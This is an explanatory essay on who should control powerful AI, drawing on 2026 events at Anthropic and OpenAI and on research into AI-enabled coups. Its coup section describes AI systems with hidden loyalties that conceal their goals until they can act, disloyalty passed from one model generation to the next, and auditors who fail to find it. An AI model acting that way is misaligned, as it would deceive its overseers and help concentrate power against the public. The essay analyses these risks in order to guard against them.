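# Who should control a powerful AI system, and how that control could be made legitimate and transferable

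## What controlling a powerful AI system involves

Control of an AI system is the ability to decide what the system does and for whom, and to change it, restrict it or switch it off. People rarely mind who controls most software, but suppose a company trains a system that outperforms every human expert at research, programming, military planning and persuasion. Someone must decide whether it works on medicines or weapons, which customers and countries may use it, and whose instructions it follows when users' requests conflict. Whoever makes those decisions could gain power over everyone else, perhaps enough to seize a state (the next section describes how). So it matters who they are, what gives them the right to decide, and whether anyone can make them give up control. A control scheme is the set of rules and mechanisms that determines who may direct, change, use, shut down or hand over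 an AI system.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Writers define these terms differently. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) uses AGI only for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks AGI could replace individual workers, and superintelligent systems could replace whole companies and nations.

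### The layers of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a party can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Control of an AI system has at least six levels, or layers, and each gives its holder a different kind of control.

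1. The model weights are the file of numbers that is the trained AI. Whoever has a copy and enough computers can run the system without asking its developer, and a stolen copy is very hard to get back.
2. Computing hardware means the chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity. Without these the file does nothing, so the owner of a data centre can stop a system it has no right to use.
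3. The model specification is the written statement of how a model should behave and whom it should obey; some developers call it a constitution. Further training is how a developer makes the model follow that text. Someone who can rewrite the one and run the other can change the system's behaviour for every user at once.
4. Access is what most people, firms and governments have. They send requests to servers that someone else runs, and the operator decides who may send them and which abilities to leave switched on.
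5. Legal ownership gives shareholders and directors the power to hire and dismiss the managers who make the decisions above.
6. The state's power to compel sits over all of these. A government can order a company to release, withhold or surrender a system, and it can back the order with fines, prison or force.

These layers were visibly separate on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not include specific details of the security concern, and the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

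Anthropic still had the weights that evening and still wrote the specification, but it depended on other companies for hardware. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among its computing suppliers. The SpaceX agreement alone costs $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters, and either side can cancel it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Ownership was spread even more widely, with Fortune (2026) counting Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several venture-capital firms among the company's backers. Members of the public can also buy shares since the company listed on Nasdaq, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI are ‘absurd’* (2026) dates to 19 November.

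Amazon supplied computing to Anthropic and held a stake in it, and may also have prompted the government's intervention. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon was the "trusted partner" that had told officials about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar ones.

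The department lifted the controls in stages, first letting about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026, citing the Commerce Secretary's letter). The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

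The power to stop an AI system is separate from the power to direct it, and a control scheme has to say who gets each. That month, the company lost the use of its best products in an evening, even though it held the weights. The government could stop the models and bargain over the terms of their return, but it never took the weights or changed the specification, and the order gave it no way to make the models do anything. A state does not always need a formal order to restrict a model. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government "picking the customers".

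### The right to hold control

Someone can control a powerful AI system without having the right to. Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to rule, and in the sociological sense it is people's belief that a ruler has that right. People may believe in a usurper's right to rule, or doubt that of a properly appointed authority. Both senses matter for AI. A holder without the right to control the system wrongs the people it governs, even if they are content. If nobody believes the holder has that right, it has to rely on force or secrecy and will probably be reluctant to give up control. Philosophers disagree about what confers the right, and a later section covers their standards, but proposed holders can largely be compared by how they were chosen, what constrains them, and how others can remove them.

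*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets out a framework for judging proposals to give an AI system authority over people, and it includes much of what the second and third tests require. In this framework, constraint means that outsiders can see what the holder does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences if it performs badly. The requirements for removal are stricter than those in most constitutions. Identifiable human institutions must have both the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement and the abilities needed to use that authority, since a legal right to shut a system down is worth little if nobody can technically do it.

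The June order does well on the first of these tests, because the Commerce Secretary serves a president whom voters chose. It does badly on the second, at least at the outset, because a company that has not heard the reasons for an order can hardly contest it. The result on the third is mixed. Voters can replace a president, but only on election day, and this order ended when the department that had issued it was satisfied.

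These questions are urgent largely because AI systems are already capable. In July 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI had developed hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure in October. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Anthropic has reasons to make that number sound impressive to investors, and writing code is not the same as deciding what to build. But Anthropic also told investors that each Claude model speeds up the development of the next. If AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, progress could become very rapid (an "intelligence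 explosion"), which might leave little time to argue about who should be in charge.

### Why not the AI itself?

In November 2026, a public row broke out over whether increasingly capable AI systems should make decisions themselves. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will hand over authority safely, and in many cases should, and that fighting to retain control is the wrong course. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also cited an old internal slide, which had surfaced in litigation, containing the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide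 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the version quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about what the company's vision was.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since Greek and Roman times, and that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to get them. He said the same argument applies, word for word, to government by AI. He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He considered such automation often desirable, but with possible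 limits on AI that builds its own successors and slower deployment where many jobs are at risk. He added that no single decision-maker should settle all of these cases.

Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had both attacked the idea of a handover to AI before the Axios article came out, and Mills presented them as critics of the Anthropic view. Altman had said earlier in November that a cure for cancer in exchange for all future agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch". Wang wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Amodei replied that some AI executives repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

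None of these men publicly defends government by AI. Anonymous sources and a denial are not enough to establish what Anthropic's employees think in private. Most of the earlier remarks by Amodei that Mills collected concern tasks, including one from February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn the decision over to AI. A remark in a 2024 essay is harder to describe that way. In it, he suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, and his post did not address that passage.

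There is a serious argument for ceding some decisions to AI. In driving, nearly everyone agrees on what a good result is, and anyone can count the crashes. If machines clearly crash less, insisting on human drivers means accepting more deaths to keep humans in control. Proponents extend the argument to curing diseases and preventing disasters, where they say refusal would at some stage become irrational or even unethical. They can draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. As Rost summarises it, an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have, and they need not understand how it reaches its decisions so long as they can check its record. Most of us treat surgeons this way, and democracies do something similar when they delegate interest rates to a central bank.

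The argument is weaker for governing than for driving. No measure like a crash count exists for a tax code or a war, because people disagree about what a good result would be. Raz's theory also requires that people can judge the record for themselves. A legislature can safely delegate to a central bank only because it can watch the bank and take the power back. Rost argues that this relation may be reversed when a system is far more capable than its overseers, with the system understanding them much better than they understand it.

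The value of self-government is a reason to object to rule by AI even if the AI has a perfect record. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "she knows better" to "she may command" the "expert/boss fallacy". Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity to interfere arbitrarily, so on his view a kind ruler whom the ruled cannot check still dominates them. Robert Dahl pressed an older objection to rule by the wise, that no identifiable group has the necessary knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have the necessary knowledge. The case against rule by AI therefore has to rest on self-government being valuable in itself, as Amodei argues, rather than on AI being bad at ruling. That seems the right basis, but anyone who adopts it must be willing to accept some worse decisions.

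None of this prevents a person from letting a machine drive, or a hospital from letting one operate. Obsolete distinguishes individuals who hand over specific decisions from a small group of technologists who make that choice for everybody, permanently. That small group is the reason to concentrate on human holders of control. Even if an AI were in charge, people would have written the specification it followed, trained it, and decided on everyone's behalf to put it in charge. Amodei similarly said that his warnings about AI companies usurping power also cover a company that usurps power and gives it to an AI.

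Control could also pass to AI systems without anyone choosing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in an October lecture that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the direction of society, based on a sense that this is inevitable rather than on approval (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as actors in society already, alongside people, states and enterprises, because they screen job applicants and decide on loans. It proposes checks and balances among the four, which human institutions would have to build. Developers might also train AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders, which would limit what the person in control could do but still leave a person in control.

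Five positions on which humans should hold control have serious defenders:

1. The companies that build the systems should keep control, since they understand them best and can correct them fastest.
2. A national government should take control, since a power this large belongs with the body that already makes law and commands force on a country's behalf.
3. A coalition of democracies should hold control jointly, so that no single government can abuse it.
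4. Nobody should hold the whole of it, and the way to ensure that is to spread ownership among many shareholders or capability among many rival systems.
5. The public should decide first whether anyone may build such a system at all, and on what terms.

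## How a few people could come to hold that control

Nobody has ever ruled alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse. If an AI system can do their jobs and will not refuse, whoever controls it could rule everyone else without their help.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Dean Ball's essay *These Parchment Barriers* traces political power to human labour. Ball works for OpenAI, but the essay gives his own views. A state enforces its decisions through soldiers and police, administers them through a bureaucracy, and pays for both by taxing what people earn and produce. All of this requires people's cooperation, so rulers have had to bargain with the people they ruled. Ball thinks this bargain could end if machines did the enforcement and administration and data centres supplied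 the revenue.

This dependence on other people's cooperation is clearest when someone tries to seize a state illegally. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described two kinds of coup in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, people inside the armed forces take over abruptly. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state gradually strips the courts and the legislature of their independence. Mature democracies very rarely suffer military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Executive coups are rare too, but Davidson counts Venezuela as a completed one and Hungary as a country that has recently moved toward one. People can also withdraw their cooperation after a coup has succeeded. In Ghana, discontent under a military government grew so widespread that the officers handed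 power back to a more democratic one.

Because soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders, a would-be autocrat has to win over many of them, usually with a justification they can repeat to themselves, and has to avoid orders they would find unbearable. This check is unreliable, and many armies have obeyed terrible orders. But it would be weaker still if AI systems replaced police and clerks, because the ruler would have far fewer people to win over.

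The check could also weaken without anyone planning a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI becomes the cheaper and better alternative, leaders in business and government come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist lose out to those who do not. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's colleagues, described where this might lead in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In her scenario, elections continue, and voters are content to choose whichever candidate offers the best handouts because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy, direct investment and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

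### Three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a few people could deliberately take control. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. The report acknowledged in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the day. It identifies three risk factors, the first of which is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution.

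A developer can train loyalty into an AI workforce, whereas a leader has to keep earning it from human staff. This can happen without malice, because leaders have real authority and can give respectable reasons for wanting obedient systems. A head of state usually commands the armed forces, so it sounds reasonable that military AI should follow that person's orders as well as the law. If nobody has specified which takes priority when the two conflict, the system may carry out an illegal order. Specifying this properly is hard because the authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. A war or other emergency would also leave less time to examine the question. Davidson told AXRP that it might be entirely legal today to program military robots to obey only the commander-in-chief.

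An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign government. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. At present the deception is crude and easy to find, and building it into a prominent model takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Both protections could weaken. If AI systems did the research, few human colleagues would be left to notice, and one generation of disloyal systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. Outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to its models. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought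 does not claim to know whether they will improve faster than methods of concealment.

The last factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. If everyone had equally good AI, different groups could keep one another in check, but access could narrow in two ways. First, the number of leading projects may fall, either because costs rise or because a government merges the projects into one. The report cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Second, access may narrow inside each project. Companies will withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public and even from most employees, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. And once AI systems do the research, human researchers will no longer need access.

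These factors reinforce each other. Someone with sole access to the best AI can more easily hide a system's loyalty from others, and a secretly loyal system can help one person fully while giving everyone else slightly worse work. The paper illustrates this with a fictional scenario, set in 2030, about the director of a centralised US government project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then makes future systems secretly loyal to himself because he fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. He ends up as head of state. The director starts with a motive that many people would share, and he works for the government rather than a company.

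### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026), published as work in progress, considers the larger possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government.

The argument depends on the project being able to make its AGI reliably follow a model specification. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over the specification, including the right to change it later. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It could, for example, automate nearly all the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. From then on, the project would decide what happened to everyone else. It might publish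 the weights or give them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

The argument holds only if AI progress is fast, sustained and concentrated. If progress is slow, rivals and governments have time to react. If it is fast but soon runs into limits, others catch up. If the project depends on outsiders to keep improving its systems, they can bargain with it or cut it off. Anthropic would not meet the last condition today, because it depends on other companies for computing power. The note claims only that current evidence does not rule out all three conditions holding at once. It also lists other outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

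### Would rivals, slow adoption or governments prevent it?

The leading developers are currently close together. On an index of capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks, GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has come near that. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, each keeping it for a median of about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI, models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four months to 14. Human judges also see little difference between the leading developers' models. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses ratings from people who compare models'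 answers, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in March. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 25-point gap means that judges prefer the stronger model about 54% of the time.

These numbers are reassuring, but less so than they look. The seven-week median is for models rather than companies, and a company's new model often overtakes its previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. The comparisons also mostly cover models that companies have announced or released. Developers use new models internally for months before the public sees them, as Forethought points out, and outsiders can't easily compare those.

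A deeper problem with relying on rivals is that they may not stay close to the leader. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, agrees that the top companies are only a few months apart, but argues that a lead of a few months would mean something quite different once AI had greatly accelerated AI research. On the index, the four-month lag of downloadable models corresponds to 8 points, so by a rough estimate the best models have been improving by 2 points a month, and a two-month lead is worth about 4 points. If automated research made everyone's progress ten times faster, to pick a figure purely for illustration, the same two months would be worth about 40 points, more than the entire distance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The gap in capability could therefore widen even if the followers sped up as much as the leader.

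Much therefore depends on how far AI is already speeding up AI research. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That supports the claim that progress can accelerate, but it is poor evidence that AI has begun to improve itself, because the change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Some experts expect more acceleration than has been measured so far. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November that forthcoming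 models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Both men are well placed to judge, but these are still predictions. Anthropic has measured the share of its code that Claude writes, but that figure does not show how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

The second objection is that institutions adopt technology slowly. This is a serious objection to the first two risk factors, which depend on governments and armies giving AI important roles. Armies buy new technology cautiously, and robots that could replace a soldier at every task do not exist. Forethought replies that military competition will push governments to adopt AI anyway, that a crisis could make them do it carelessly, and that a coup has never required a whole army. The objection is weaker against exclusive access, since a small group could use superhuman strategic advice or hacking ability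 even if no ministry had adopted AI. It is also weaker if AI speeds up the development of robots and weapons. Slow adoption therefore gives governments time, perhaps a good deal of it, but they would have to use it to set rules.

The last objection is that states have armies and companies do not. Forethought's note accepts this and considers a private company the least likely organisation to become a world government. A company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger becomes obvious. The US government's June order against Anthropic supports that view. A government-led project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until the leading state shared the weights, but that would be harder against a coalition that already contained most of the chip industry.

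Governments' power to stop AI companies shifts the danger from companies to governments more than it reduces it. The post *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points, because a company would have to get past its own government. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. The author says the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model that is also based on gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages.

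States might also lose their advantage over time. Cotra expects police and armies to need AI to defend against AI, as software developers already do when they look for security flaws. If one company's system became much better than all the others, the government could come to depend on that company for its defence. The government could step in if it noticed this early, but it would be in a much weaker position if its forces already relied on the system.

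### Could one holder be safer than many?

Most writers on this subject treat rule by one person as the outcome to prevent. A few argue that it might be the least bad outcome available, and their argument is stronger than it first appears.

On one view, the fewer people who control AI systems that can invent new weapons or build still more powerful AI, the better. If many people each controlled such a system, one vicious or reckless owner could cause a catastrophe unless somebody had a defence against every new weapon ready in time. Constant surveillance of everyone might prevent the catastrophe, but whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI around was meant to avoid.

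Supporters of this argument also claim that secure power would remove most of a ruler's reasons to harm people. Rulers have mostly harmed their subjects out of greed, fear of being overthrown, or ignorance. King Leopold II of Belgium let his agents brutalise the Congolese to get rubber, and some of the worst famines under dictators owed more to false reports and bad planning than to malice. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no use for forced labour, no rivals to fear and accurate information on request. Such a ruler could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, so even mild goodwill might be enough, and a long life in perfect safety might increase it. Supporters admit that a sadist in this position would be horrific. They tend to offer the idea as a last resort, and would prefer to delay building such AI or to build AI that acts on good values rather than on one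 person's orders.

One reply is that the argument relies on the goodwill of an average person, who is unlikely to end up in sole control of the world's most powerful AI. Whoever does will probably have wanted that control badly and beaten others who wanted it too. A project that seems likely to gain such power will also attract people who want power.

The reply about corruption is that people behave decently partly because others can challenge them, and a ruler who needs nobody can ignore those challenges. Accurate information helps only a ruler who wants to hear it, and many rulers have preferred advisers who agree with them. A ruler with sincere convictions might also impose a religion or a theory of the good life on people who want neither. Leopold's example is awkward for the optimists because the Belgians, whom he treated well while his agents terrorised the Congo, had a constitution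 and a parliament, so accountability seems to have mattered as well as greed. A ruler who gains nothing by exploiting people also has no practical reason to look after them, which brings back the original problem of a population that can no longer refuse.

The most serious reply seems to be that this control could be irreversible, which would matter even if the optimists are right about human nature. Good people make moral mistakes, and others usually correct them by arguing, voting, or waiting for the ruler to die. Forethought warns that someone who seized power with AI could also use AI to preserve their goals and pursue them indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* likewise predicts that people who gained power this way would use their advantage in AI to secure that power further. A single ruler would also bring a single set of values. According to *The value of moral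 diversity*, a wider range of values among the powerful has costs, but it lets people who want different things bargain with each other and plausibly improves their thinking.

The minority are right that giving everyone AI that can invent weapons would be dangerous, but that does not mean one person should control it. A group whose members can block one another would also keep it out of most people's hands, without depending entirely on one person's character. Several of the five positions propose some version of such a group.

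### What would make the concern larger or smaller

The most useful evidence would come from inside the companies. If outside inspectors could compare unreleased models and found the developers still within weeks of each other, the claim about a world government would look much weaker. It would look stronger if one company's lead kept growing for a year, especially if that company had handed most of its research to AI. Measuring how much AI speeds up research would also help. AI might write nearly all of a company's code and still bring the next model forward very little, because experiments need scarce computing power, and in that case a small lead would stay small.

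Researchers can directly test whether hidden loyalties are detectable by having one team plant them in a model and a separate team of auditors look for them. It would be good news if the auditors regularly found them with only the access that real inspectors get. If they repeatedly failed, that would be a strong reason to keep AI out of armies until auditors improved.

Concern about a few people taking control should grow if a state deploys weapons that follow one person's orders even when those orders are illegal, or replaces large numbers of officials with AI systems that obey its leader. It should also grow if a government merges the leading developers into a single project, since that would remove the rivals who are now only weeks or months behind the front-runner.

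## The case for leaving control with the companies

The best reason for leaving control with the companies is that a government, which is stronger than they are, can still oversee them. Companies also answer to more parties than a government does. Courts can fine them, regulators can take their products off the market, legislators can pass laws against them, and customers can go to a competitor. If a government ran the most capable AI system itself, only its own judges and voters could hold it to account, and the system might help it ignore both.

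Company control might also preserve some of the check that soldiers and officials have provided, because a government that has to get its AI from a company still needs the company's consent. Moran reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon this year over military use of its models. An official who started the same dispute inside a state laboratory might lose their job.

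The companies also know their systems best. Anthropic's engineers understand how Claude behaves better than any ministry does, and they can retrain or withdraw it as soon as they find a fault. A ministry that took over would have to hire the same engineers. This expertise is a good reason to let companies run the systems, but it does little to justify letting them decide who may use the systems and for what, because knowing how a model behaves gives engineers no special insight into whether a police force should have it.

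Competition lets dissatisfied customers and staff leave for a rival company. The leading developers are closely matched, so a company that treats its customers badly can lose them quickly. Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements over safety and founded Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). In November 2023 he rejected a proposal to merge the two companies, which kept them rivals. Under a single state project, staff who disagreed with how it was run would have no comparable place to work.

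But competition also punishes caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus Anthropic published before its stock-market listing that the company will not slow down on its own. He reads its business plan as depending on AI systems improving AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If the plan works, it could set off an intelligence explosion that would put one company far ahead of the rest. Rivalry is therefore not enough to restrain companies, and it matters a great deal who inside a company can stop its leaders.

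### Anthropic's five kinds of share

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic told investors that the way it divides these powers has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

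The prospectus of 26 October 2026 set out five classes of share. Two of them consist of a single share each.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
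| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders keep their 50.1% of this vote even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Issuing more stock does not dilute it either. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that public investors put $81.3 billion into the company in November. These investors cannot outvote the founders or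 the trust.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share. If no majority forms, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The public therefore has a real say only when the founders are divided, and even then the founders hold a large part of the Class A vote. Each founder has about 1.6% of the company's total voting power through their own stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven founders' holdings and the Class F share carry roughly 61% of the total.

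Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts of the prospectus, found no founders' share in the first draft, which left control with the trust. Anthropic added the share in a later amendment and gave it no expiry date. The company explains that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders may well be good stewards, but they are making this claim about themselves, and nobody outside the company had a vote on it.

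The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main counterweight. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect a majority of the company's board. Four of the Trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. That could matter, because trustees who are good at spotting conflicts of interest may still have to rely on the company's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

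Outsiders have had trouble finding out how secure the trust is. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early October, loops (2026) complained that Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the agreement might contain other rules. The author presumes it includes some way for a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

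### A disagreement over a release

An example shows how these powers fit together. Suppose the executives want to release a new model next spring and all seven founders agree, but the trustees think it is unsafe.

1. **The executives decide to go ahead.** The trustees can advise against the release, but they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. At this point the founders prevail.

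2. **The board takes up the question.** If all four directors whom the trust elected vote for a delay, they outvote the other three. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because shareholders vote on directors and resolutions and don't vote on product launches. The trust prevails, provided that all four seats are filled. In early October one of them was vacant. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so a board split three to three would have left the decision to Amodei.

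3. **One or more of the trust's directors side with the executives.** Directors must use their own judgement and need not do what the trustees want. The trust can remove them and elect others, and the founders have no vote on those seats. The trust still prevails, but replacing directors takes time, and by then customers may already have the model.

4. **The chief executive defies the new board.** NDTV Profit found no power in the prospectus for the trust to dismiss him. The directors would have to do it, as they could in most companies. The trust wins on paper, and the new chief executive then needs people who are willing to work for him.

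5. **The founders try to take away the trust's powers.** Their 50.1% does not appear to be enough. Before the listing, the charter contained no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting its share into ordinary stock required its own consent. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the founders can win in the end, but only with the staff behind them.

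So the trust has more power than the founders in the boardroom, but possibly less in a fight over the rules. Employees could decide the last two steps. Class E gives them only limited formal votes, but the company can't ignore them because it sells the work of a few thousand people who are hard to replace.

### When the founders leave

Anthropic has also written down what happens as its founders leave, which many founder-controlled companies fail to do. The Class F share stays in force until Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves fewer people controlling the same 50.1%. Because only continuing founders vote, two people could direct that 50.1% once three founders were left.

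When the Class F share lapses, the Class A shareholders gain control of the general vote. The board then divides into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to a Reuters report carried by the news site KSL. Companies have long used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust continues to elect most of the directors. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold that share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

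These rules allow control to be transferred without a fight, and they rightly prevent the founders from simply leaving their votes to their children. But control passes from seven people who chose themselves to five who choose one another. The public never has a say, and neither do the customers or governments that would have to live with the results.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders worried about who should control powerful AI before their own systems were powerful. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started the laboratory as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 they thought it needed far more money than donors would give, and began to discuss a for-profit company. OpenAI later said that Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control and to be chief executive.

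In September 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman about his and Brockman's concerns. In the email, which became public in 2024 through Musk's litigation, he described OpenAI's goal as "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, might create such a dictatorship. Sutskever replied that this was a reason not to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself if he chose to. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had convinced Sutskever and Brockman that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. Sutskever also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him. Musk left the board in early 2018.

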